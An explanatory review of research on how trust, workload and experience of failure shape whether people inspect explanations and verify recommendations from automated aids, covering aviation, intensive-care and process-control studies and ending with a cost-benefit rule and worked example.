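# How trust in automated recommenders shapes when users inspect their explanations

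## What do trust, reliance and inspection mean here?

An automated recommender proposes an answer, a diagnosis or an action, which a person may then accept or reject. Many recommenders also show an explanation, which is whatever the system displays as its reason for the proposal. Designers add explanations largely hoping they will help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. But people who work with a recommender that is usually right tend to stop reading its explanations, and look at them mainly when a recommendation surprises them. Researchers in aviation, medicine and computing have studied this habit under several names, and have not always meant the same thing by "trust", "reliance" or "checking".

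### A dose recommendation at the bedside

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, watched 19 intensive care doctors work through simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and vital signs monitor, and told an experimenter acting as the nurse how much intravenous fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. A screen beside the bed then showed an AI system's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could keep or change the original prescription. The AI system was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations themselves, making the dose dangerously high or low in two of the six cases.

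Inspection means reading the explanations on that screen. Verification means going back to the chart, the monitor or the patient for information that doesn't come from the recommender. Reliance means prescribing a dose because the system recommended it. Trust is harder to observe because it is an attitude, and a doctor can trust the system without doing anything.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. The paper adopts a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because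 engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also influence behaviour, so a tired doctor might follow a recommender they consider mediocre.

Other researchers use "trust" for the intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile this definition with Lee and See's, reports that these are the two most cited by people working on trust in AI. In its model, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A doctor might think equally well of the recommender for two patients, but follow it on a small change in fluid and not on a tripled dose of noradrenaline. Keeping the word for the attitude is useful because it leaves open whether trust causes people to accept recommendations and skip the reasons.

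Inspection and verification are also distinct. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed 56 medical students and doctors an AI recommendation while asking them whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Half of the participants could click "View evidence" to open a card that pointed to the part of the image worth checking. The researchers sorted every trial by whether the participant's answer matched the recommendation and whether the participant had taken any recorded checking action. All four possible states occurred: adopting without verifying, verifying and then adopting, verifying and then rejecting, and rejecting without verifying.

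Han and colleagues counted opening the card and zooming in on the X-ray as the same thing, but this report treats them as different. Reading the card is inspection, because the card comes from the recommender's side of the interface. Zooming in on the X-ray is verification, and a user can do either without the other. The difference mattered in the intensive care simulation, where each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or dangerous. A doctor could have read all of them without learning which it was, unless the dose itself looked wrong beside them.

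Users can also reject a recommendation without doing much of either. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) reported on all 38 doctors from the same simulation. The doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses, but those whose gaze the researchers could track looked no more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor than they did after a safe dose. They had already assessed the patient and committed to a prescription, so they could probably see from the recommended dose alone that something was wrong. An expectation conflict occurs when a recommendation differs from what the user thought right or likely.

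### Calibration and the ways reliance fails

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also described two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system rather than to the whole. If the intensive care recommender were excellent on fluids and poor on noradrenaline, a doctor with a single overall level of trust would trust the fluid doses too little and the noradrenaline doses too much, even if that level matched the system's average reliability.

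Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Both terms describe behaviour in single cases, so either can occur even when trust is calibrated. If a recommender is right 95 times in 100, and a doctor expects that and follows it every time, the doctor's trust is calibrated but the doctor still overrelies five times. Usage also varies. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) uses "overtrust" for what this section calls overreliance, when a participant gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion.

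Measuring reliance takes some care, because agreement is not reliance. Han and colleagues counted a recommendation as adopted if the final answer matched it, and this includes everyone who would have given the same answer unaided. A two-step workflow, in which users record their own answer before they see the recommendation, gets round the problem. Nagendran and colleagues used one, and could therefore compute the influence of the advice as

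(final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose).

A doctor who first orders 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 200 has an influence score of 0.5, because the order moved halfway to the recommendation. Keeping the first order scores 0 and adopting the recommendation scores 1. If the first order already equals the recommendation, the score's denominator is zero and influence can't be measured.

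Two older terms describe relying too heavily on automation. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Lee and See described the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and to commission errors, when a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as a doctor who orders one of the dangerous doses. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

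### What an explanation can look like

The most common explanations in these experiments are factor weights, which list the inputs that moved the system towards its recommendation and how much each one contributed. One panel in the intensive care simulation ranked the five most important pieces of patient data. The same weights can be shown in different forms. Spillner and colleagues asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, and gave them an AI suggestion. Its weights appeared as red and green shading on the student's data, as a bar chart or as written text. Compared with people who saw no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long over their final decision with the shading, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text.

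An explanation can also consist of similar past cases. The intensive care screen showed the three training examples that had most influenced the recommendation. The doctor then had to judge how closely those patients resembled the current one, which takes more effort than reading a ranked list.

Written reasons give an argument in ordinary language. On the same screen, a short text compared the recommended dose with the alternatives. It drew on Q-values, which are a learning system's estimates of the total future reward that each possible action will bring, and so it indicated whether the recommended dose was far better than the next best or only slightly better. (The remaining panel gave the change in short-term mortality that the AI predicted from the new dose, which is a forecast more than a reason.)

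Quoted evidence, such as a passage from a source document, gives the reader something to check outside the recommender. The X-ray card in Han and colleagues' experiment was similar. It named a region of the image and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung, but gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heatmap. Explanations like these are useful mainly to people who then check the source or image.

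Explanations also differ in whether the system shows them automatically or only when the user asks for them (on-demand explanations). The intensive care panels appeared with the dose, whereas the X-ray card was on demand. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles with user studies, 85 of which described their explanation design. In 44 of these, users could query or adjust the explanation, and in 42 it was static (one article had both).

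### How researchers measure inspection

Most studies of explanations do not measure whether people read the explanations. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles, found through literature searches that ended in January 2024, and counted 126 measurements of explainability. Only 13 recorded what people did with the explanation: five counted clicks, four measured time spent, three noted whether people opened or skipped the explanation, and one tracked how they came to start it. The rest were mainly questionnaire ratings.

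Clicks are the cleanest of these records, but they exist only where the explanation is on demand. A click shows that someone opened the explanation, but not how much of it they read. People can also think carefully without clicking. In the X-ray experiment, a participant who studied the image closely without zooming or opening the card was recorded as not having verified.

Reading time can measure inspection when explanations are always on display, but it also includes time spent on other things. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the text explanations took longer partly because they were longer. A short time is also poor evidence that a user was careless. Participants spent under five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation in 44.8% of cases, but final decisions that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds.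 Harder cases presumably took longer, so this difference does not show that deciding quickly improves accuracy.

Time measures can be unstable too. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote for visualisations of AI reasoning, and recorded how long people stayed on each page. In the main sample of 128 people, the median time rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds when the explanations were present. In a second sample of 63, using the same instrument and platform, it rose by between 80% and 158%, depending on the scenario. The timer also ran while people entered their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab. The researchers could not explain the gap between the samples and treated it as a genuine discrepancy.

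Eye tracking comes closest to recording inspection. In the intensive care simulation, doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes, and software counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Larger surfaces catch more glances by accident, so Nagendran and colleagues divided the gaze each surface drew by the amount expected by chance. The ratio was 12.5 for the vital signs monitor, 6.5 for the AI screen and 1.6 for the paper chart. But dense text needs more fixations than a simple graphic, so a higher count for one explanation does not prove greater interest in it.

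Looking at an explanation also doesn't mean understanding it. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about twice as often while looking at the AI areas as at the chart, monitor and patient (23.7 against 12.0 blinks a minute), so they may have been taking in less than their fixations suggest. Results can also depend on which gaze measure is used. In the X-ray experiment, people with the evidence card looked at the image for longer when the AI was wrong, but the share of their decision time spent on the image hardly changed. Eye tracking doesn't produce usable data for everyone, either. Festor and colleagues got usable gaze data from 19 of their 38 doctors, and senior doctors made up 55% of the whole group but 32% of those 19.

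A blunter method is to hide a question or an instruction inside the explanation and see who responds. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction telling participants to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI suggestion. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. This is strong evidence that most of them did not read that explanation through, but weak evidence that they were not trying, and the researchers later judged the test badly designed for measuring effort. They had put the instruction in the easiest task, where every participant had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so there was little reason to read on. Someone who glanced at the explanation and took in the main factors would have failed the test, just like someone who never looked at it.

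Self-reports are easy to collect and can capture things no sensor measures, such as whether an explanation felt like hard work. *Less or More* (2025), a study of very short explanations on very small devices, asked participants how much mental effort they had spent reading the explanation, and logged how quickly they acted and how often they accepted the recommendation. But people are unreliable at reporting their own attention. For example, the intensive care doctors' ratings of the explanations did not track their gaze. Asking people to think aloud as they work avoids relying on memory, but talking adds to their mental load and can change how they do the task.

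Measuring inspection may also change it. People may read an explanation only because they know a camera is tracking their eyes or have learned to expect a question about the explanation. Spillner and colleagues ended their study unsure how to measure attention to explanations without prompting it.

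## Why do people stop checking automation that works well?

Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators and simulated control rooms, and much of it predates today's explanation interfaces. The automation in these experiments raised alarms or proposed diagnoses without giving reasons, and participants could check it only against raw information such as gauges, radar screens and tank levels. The experiments therefore measured whether people verified the automation's output, which bears only indirectly on whether people read explanations. But they show in some detail how people's attention changes when a system is usually right.

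### Monitoring an automated system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the two experiments on which most later work builds. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. In the first experiment, they did three tasks at once: keeping a drifting target centred on the screen, managing the fuel in a set of tanks, and watching engine gauges for malfunctions. They did the first two tasks manually. An automated routine normally detected the malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

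For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 88% or a little over half. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups' detection rates had diverged. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, participants caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. Average reliability was about the same in both conditions, because the constant condition included both levels, so the difference came from whether reliability changed. People seem to have kept watching the routine when its performance shifted and stopped when it stayed the same.

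In the second experiment, engine monitoring was the only task. Participants caught nearly every failure, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So people with nothing else to do will keep watching a reliable system, at least for half an hour at a time. They monitor it less well when watching it takes attention away from other work.

Even the better version of this routine missed about one malfunction in eight, which is far worse than most real systems. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple vigilance task, watching a display for a rare signal. The three-task group was worse at spotting the failure than people who monitored the engine without automation. More of the three-task group caught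 the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten.

The people who only monitored the engine did equally well early and late. But Molloy and Parasuraman found that the vigilance group also declined, although it had only one thing to watch. Competition between tasks therefore can't fully explain the decline, and part of it may come from the boredom of waiting for a rare event.

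Professionals show the same pattern. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman studied experienced air traffic controllers using an aid that warned when two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. When the aid failed to flag such a conflict, the controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked less at the radar display, where it was visible. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

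Putting the automated display where people were already looking did not solve this problem in two studies. In the early experiments, the engine gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved them to the centre, and people still monitored them poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone following the target was also looking at the gauges. Participants still missed automation failures because their attention was on the tracking.

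In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily gave the engine monitoring back to participants, who caught more failures after the automation resumed. This fits the idea that their attention had drifted away from the gauges, although the manual work may also have refreshed their sense of how the gauges normally behave.

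### Following wrong advice

A routine that misses a malfunction gives no alert, while a recommender that is wrong gives the user bad advice they can act on. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term "automation bias", studied both situations with pilots and students, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* collects their results.

In one simulation, 75% of pilots with an electronic checklist followed its wrong recommendation, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. In another, pilots received a false alert about an engine, and all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards 67% remembered at least one other sign that had confirmed the alert, though the simulator had shown none. Shutting down an engine on an alert is not foolish in itself, since delay is dangerous if the alert is genuine. The false memories are harder to excuse, because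 they suggest that the alert changed what the pilots believed they had seen on their other instruments. (They may also have formed later, when the pilots had to account for what they had done.)

In the student experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 volunteers to fly a basic simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The review reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to flag and followed its advice on about 65% of the occasions when it was wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students who had only the flight instruments did much better. The aid therefore made people worse at noticing events that they could detect without it. The volunteers were not pilots and no lives were at stake, so these percentages are a poor guide to error rates in airline cockpits.

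These error rates don't show how the errors happened. A person may follow wrong advice because they never looked at the instruments, or because they looked and believed the advice anyway. Skitka and her colleagues allowed for both possibilities, but telling them apart requires a record of what each person consulted before deciding.

### Measuring what people check

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology built such a record with a simulation called AutoCAMS. The participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range by itself. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. The participant can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, but has to click on each reading to see it, and the reading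 disappears after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the participant has to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at random.

Because every reading needs a click, the log file contains a record of verification. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, worked out in advance which readings a careful operator would need for each diagnosis, and calculated for each participant

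verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ all readings relevant to that diagnosis.

The score is the share of relevant readings that an operator opens for a diagnosis. An operator who opens two of four scores 0.5. The score doesn't depend on whether the aid is right, so researchers can compute it for the many correct diagnoses that come before a wrong one and see whether people had already stopped checking.

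Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) first used this method to test whether experiencing failures in training would keep people checking. One group saw the aid make several wrong diagnoses during training, and the other was only told that it might fail. In the test that followed, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Across both groups, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, and they tended to have checked less.

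Bahner and colleagues then tested a different kind of failure. Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who had not followed the procedure. During training the aid gave only correct diagnoses, but for half of the students it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. All the students had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In the test, which had 14 faults, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the rest correctly.

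Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched more closely while everything seemed normal, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for students who had only heard a warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the second. But both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Experiencing missed alarms had made students doubt the aid when it was silent, but not when it gave a diagnosis. In the earlier experiment, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch more closely between alarms.

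The students' doubts were specific in Lee and See's sense, meaning that they applied to part of the system and not to all of it. This was reasonable, because the diagnoses in training had all been correct. But it suggests that a single bad experience with a recommender may protect people only against the same kind of failure.

On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it had opened 49%. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people make commission errors because they have got out of the habit of checking. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong.

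### Looking without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, followed up on that fifth in two more experiments with AutoCAMS. In the first, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The aids were right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

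Checking did decline over these 18 faults, but selectively. The researchers distinguished readings that were merely useful for checking a diagnosis from those needed to confirm it beyond doubt. Students opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. (This figure is not comparable with Bahner and colleagues' 60%, which counts every relevant reading.) The students had learned which checks they could drop without losing anything. The decline was therefore mostly a gain in efficiency, though the number of clicks alone could have been mistaken for a sign of complacency.

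Students also skipped more checks when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis required two readings, but 91.1% when it also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Most of the shortfall on these difficult checks came from the group whose aid did everything itself, who usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions. They also took about 21 seconds to accept a diagnosis, compared with about 28 in the other two aided groups, although the diagnoses were the same. Manzey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. Those operators spent more time checking than operators with a less automated aid. This may be because a fixed interval removes the reward for confirming quickly,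 though the groups also differed in time pressure and practice.

When the wrong diagnosis came, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every necessary reading before following the diagnosis. Students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ in how many checks they made, but they did differ in how long they spent on each reading. Those who rejected it slowed down when the readings contradicted it, while those who followed it kept to their normal speed.

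The second experiment tested whether these students had taken in what they looked at. Eighty-eight students used the most automated aid, and the simulation stopped as soon as they had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which readings they had checked and what the readings had shown. Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. The other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

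Three of the four who had looked without taking in what they saw said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was much lower. Mosier's pilots had similarly remembered signs that fitted a false alert. Manzey and colleagues compare the effect to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator study in which airline pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode.

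Four students are too few to show how common this is, but the two experiments together suggest that checking can become a routine that people carry out without expecting to find anything. Such people would appear in a click record as having verified, and even eye tracking would show them looking in the right place. People also seem to seldom side with the aid after weighing it against the evidence.

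### How success feeds back into less checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combines these findings in a feedback model. How readily a person becomes complacent depends on the system, especially its reliability and consistency, and on the person's attitudes to technology. Workload and tiredness then influence how much attention the person moves away from the raw information. If the system is right, as it usually is, the person has saved effort without visible harm and is likely to check a little less next time. Other researchers call this "learned carelessness". If the system fails and the person notices, they start checking more.

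The loop starts easily and is hard for the person in it to stop. Someone who has cut back on checking sees the same good results as someone who checks everything, so they get no sign that they have cut back too far until an error gets through. Even then, they learn from the error only if they find out about it. In the simulations, a red light stays on after a wrong repair, but a doctor or an analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation may never find out it was wrong.

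The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was designed to test both directions of this loop. Half of the 88 students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session, and half did not. Within each half, some then saw 5 correct diagnoses and others saw 20 before the critical wrong one. (*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, is an earlier report of the same experiment.)

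Only 2 of the 44 students who had met an early failure followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. People are much more likely to miss a system's first failure than its later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. It also appeared in Bahner and colleagues' experiment among students who had only heard a warning. Eighty per cent overlooked the first missed alarm, but only 22% overlooked the second, about the same rate as in the group that had met missed alarms in training.

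The length of the successful run had no such effect. Among students who had not met a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 after 20 correct ones. If anything, this is the opposite of what the model predicts, but with so few errors it could easily be chance. The students also didn't check necessary readings significantly less as the session went on. So these experiments support the half of the loop in which failure restores checking more than the half in which success gradually reduces it. The 1993 experiments did find a decline within about 20 minutes, but those participants were doing two demanding manual tasks at the same time. A two-hour session may also be too short to show a decline, since people use real systems for months or years.

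Warning users that a recommender can be wrong is therefore no substitute for letting them see it fail. The researchers in Berlin told all their participants that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it, but many still followed its first wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support this conclusion for instructions, but it looks too strong for training, because practice with actual failures did reduce errors when people faced the same kind of failure again.

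### Does trust cause people to stop checking?

The usual explanation is that people check less because they trust the system more. In this account, success builds trust and makes checking seem unnecessary, until a failure destroys that trust and people start checking again. Parts of this account are well supported. Lee and Moray (1992) studied people running a simulated process plant and found that even one failure could lower their trust considerably, and that it then took a long time to recover.

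Manzey and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked students to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Among students who saw no failures, trust rose over the first three 30-minute blocks. Among those who got a wrong diagnosis at the start, trust dropped sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure, and trust never reached the level of the group that saw no failures.

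Neither group checked less as its trust rose, although both should have if trust controlled checking. Students who had met no failure opened 92.0% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline while their trust was rising. Students who had met the early failure opened 97.4%, and kept this up after their trust had returned to its starting level. The early failure changed what students did for the rest of the session, whether or not they still felt wary of the aid.

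This is good evidence against a simple version of the account, but both groups checked nearly everything, so checking had little room to vary. The researchers had also told the students to check and paid them to take part, which may have kept checking high whatever they felt. The group with lower trust checked more on average, as the account predicts.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found more support for the idea that trust reduces monitoring. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft manually while monitoring several displays for failures. Trust rose with the system's reliability, and people who trusted it more monitored less well. But reliability could have caused both the higher trust and the poorer monitoring. When a system seldom fails, people have reason to rate it highly, and they also have fewer failures to practise on and fewer reminders to look. Trust and poor monitoring would then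 be correlated even if trust itself had no effect on monitoring.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* covers several other studies in which questionnaire measures of trust predicted monitoring weakly or not at all. Workload and constant reliability have much larger and more consistent effects. In the 1993 experiments, people detected a third of the failures when they also had two manual tasks, and nearly all of them when those tasks were removed. It seems unlikely that removing the tasks made people trust the automation less.

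Defenders of the trust account can reasonably reply that the correlations are weak because a single question measures trust crudely, and random measurement error makes any relationship look weaker than it is. People's trust can also be more specific than the question. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study doubted the alarms but not the diagnoses, so asking how much they trusted "the system" would not have predicted either kind of checking very well. This reply works less well against Manzey and colleagues, who asked about the aid that gave the diagnoses and found that trust and checking changed differently over time.

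Trust may matter only when attention is scarce. Someone with a single display to watch has nothing else to attend to and will watch it whether or not they trust it, but someone with three tasks has to neglect one, and trust may influence which. If so, trust could have played a role in the 1993 results, but it would not stop anyone checking on its own. To settle this, experiments would need to change people's trust without changing their workload or their experience of the system. The experiments described here instead changed reliability, workload or exposure to failure, each of which can affect behaviour in ways that don't depend on trust.

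The best-supported reasons so far for why people stop checking are that other work competes for their attention, checking takes effort, and they have never seen the system fail. People who haven't seen it fail often trust it too. That trust probably has some effect of its own, but ratings on a trust questionnaire are poor evidence of whether someone is still checking.

### Is "complacency" an explanation at all?

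Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raised a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models*. They argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that passes for a scientific explanation. An investigator finds that a crew missed a failure, concludes that the crew was complacent, and then cites the missed failure as evidence. The label adds nothing to the facts it is supposed to explain, and no observation could show that it was wrong. It also tends to place the fault in the operator's character, when the operator may have been doing several jobs at once with a system that had never failed before.

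The objection applies to many accident reports and, to some extent, to the early experiments. In 1993, the evidence that people had become complacent was that they missed failures. The comparison between conditions did show that constant reliability and competing tasks cause misses, but calling this effect "complacency" did not identify what had changed in the people.

In reply, Parasuraman and other researchers argued that they define complacency by measurements and that it makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. The best example is the verification score, which records what people checked while the aid was still right, before there was any failure to explain. If insufficient checking causes commission errors, people with low scores should make more of them. Bahner and colleagues found that they did. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, however, people who followed the wrong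 diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it. The researchers had to add to their account the idea that people can look at information without taking it in. Complacency is more than a label because evidence can count against it, though the same result shows that a failure to check explains only about half of the errors.

The reply is less successful on the question of how much checking is enough. Calling someone complacent implies that they checked less than they should have, which requires a standard. Under the Berlin researchers' standard, which they took from the task, an operator should open every reading needed to confirm the diagnosis. Neville Moray, who had studied trust with Lee, pointed out that an operator with several things to watch should look at a reliable one only occasionally, and may therefore miss a failure without having done anything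 wrong.

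## When is it reasonable not to check?

Moray developed this point with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and on his own in 2003. On this view, an operator is complacent only if they check the displays less often than an optimal observer would, meaning someone who knew how each one behaves and how serious a missed failure would be.

### The optimal observer

Engineers can calculate how often an operator needs to look at a gauge whose needle moves continuously. An observer needs at least 2W readings a second to keep track of a signal that fluctuates at most W times a second. A needle that swings at most once every ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds, and one that swings at most once an hour needs a look every half hour. An operator who checks the slow gauge twice an hour meets this requirement but could still miss a fault that came and went within ten minutes, because the theory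 assumes that the needle never swings faster than usual.

Moray and Inagaki also questioned whether operators are to blame, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). If an operator has to open three menus to see a reading, it makes sense to check it less often, and the designer is responsible for that.

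A standard of optimal monitoring helps with Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that complacency is a circular explanation, since researchers can work out the optimum before anyone has missed anything. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, still define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". But the definition is hard to apply unless someone has calculated the optimum for the task.

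In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of Moray's argument, in which people should always check a more reliable system less often.

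When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people using automation whose reliability was high and constant had monitored less efficiently than the others. This could be complacency, but looking too often is also inefficient. The group's monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that complacency explained the group's poor performance. Perhaps the participants were still learning how to divide their attention.

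### A rule for reading explanations

A user with a recommendation in front of them faces a simpler choice than an operator with a wall of gauges. They can accept it now or read the explanation first. For a user who would otherwise accept, reading is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

where

- p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong;
- d is the chance that reading exposes a wrong recommendation;
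- L is the loss from accepting a wrong one;
- c is the cost of reading, mostly time and effort;
- f is the chance that reading makes the user reject a right recommendation;
- M is the loss from rejecting a right one.

The left side is the expected gain from reading the explanation. Reading helps only if the recommendation is wrong and the explanation reveals this, which happens with probability p × d and avoids a loss of L. The right side is the expected loss from reading. The user loses c every time. If the recommendation is right, which has probability 1 − p, there is also a chance f that the explanation leads them to reject it and lose M. This can happen when the explanation for a sound recommendation cites a factor the user thinks is irrelevant, for example.

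Reading an explanation can be pointless if any one of the three terms on the left is small. A user may skip it because the recommender is nearly always right, because mistakes do little harm, or because the explanation would look equally convincing whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In the intensive care simulation, the explanations were the same for safe and dangerous doses, so d was close to zero unless the doctor compared them with the dose or the patient. Doctors who ignored them therefore lost little, regardless of how much they trusted the system.

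The rule simplifies by treating reading as all or nothing, when people can also skim. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can give a task to an AI system and then choose how thoroughly to check the result. In this model, the first checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones, such as recalculating the answer or asking an expert, take more effort and add less. So a quick look may be worthwhile when a full check is not. The model also includes the effort of redoing the task, which the worker must do after finding an error. L in the rule above should therefore be the loss the user avoids minus the effort of correcting the error.

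The rule also leaves out a third option, which is to ignore the recommendation. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes this option in a model of people reading research papers that may rest on an AI system's answer. A reader can trust a finding, ignore it, or pay to verify it. Verification is best only when the finding's chance of being right lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, a check is so unlikely to confirm the finding that the reader does better to ignore it, and above the upper limit the reader does better to trust it. Raising the cost of verification brings the limits closer together, and above a certain cost verification is never the best choice, however reliable the finding is.

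### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5% of a recommender's proposals are wrong. The user's expectations conflict with 80% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones. A user who reads the explanations catches half of the wrong proposals (d = 0.5) and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02). Accepting a wrong proposal costs $500, rejecting a right one costs $100, and reading an explanation costs $2 of the user's time.

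The user doesn't know whether a given proposal is wrong, but does know whether it is surprising. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, turns this into a new value of p. After a conflict it is

p = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 = 29.6%.

If the proposal matches what the user expected, the same calculation uses 0.2 in place of 0.8 and 0.9 in place of 0.1, so the chance that the proposal is wrong is 0.01 ÷ 0.865, or 1.2%. A surprising proposal is therefore about 25 times as likely to be wrong as an expected one.

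| | After a conflict | After a match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposals | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Chance that the proposal is wrong (p) | 29.6% | 1.2% |
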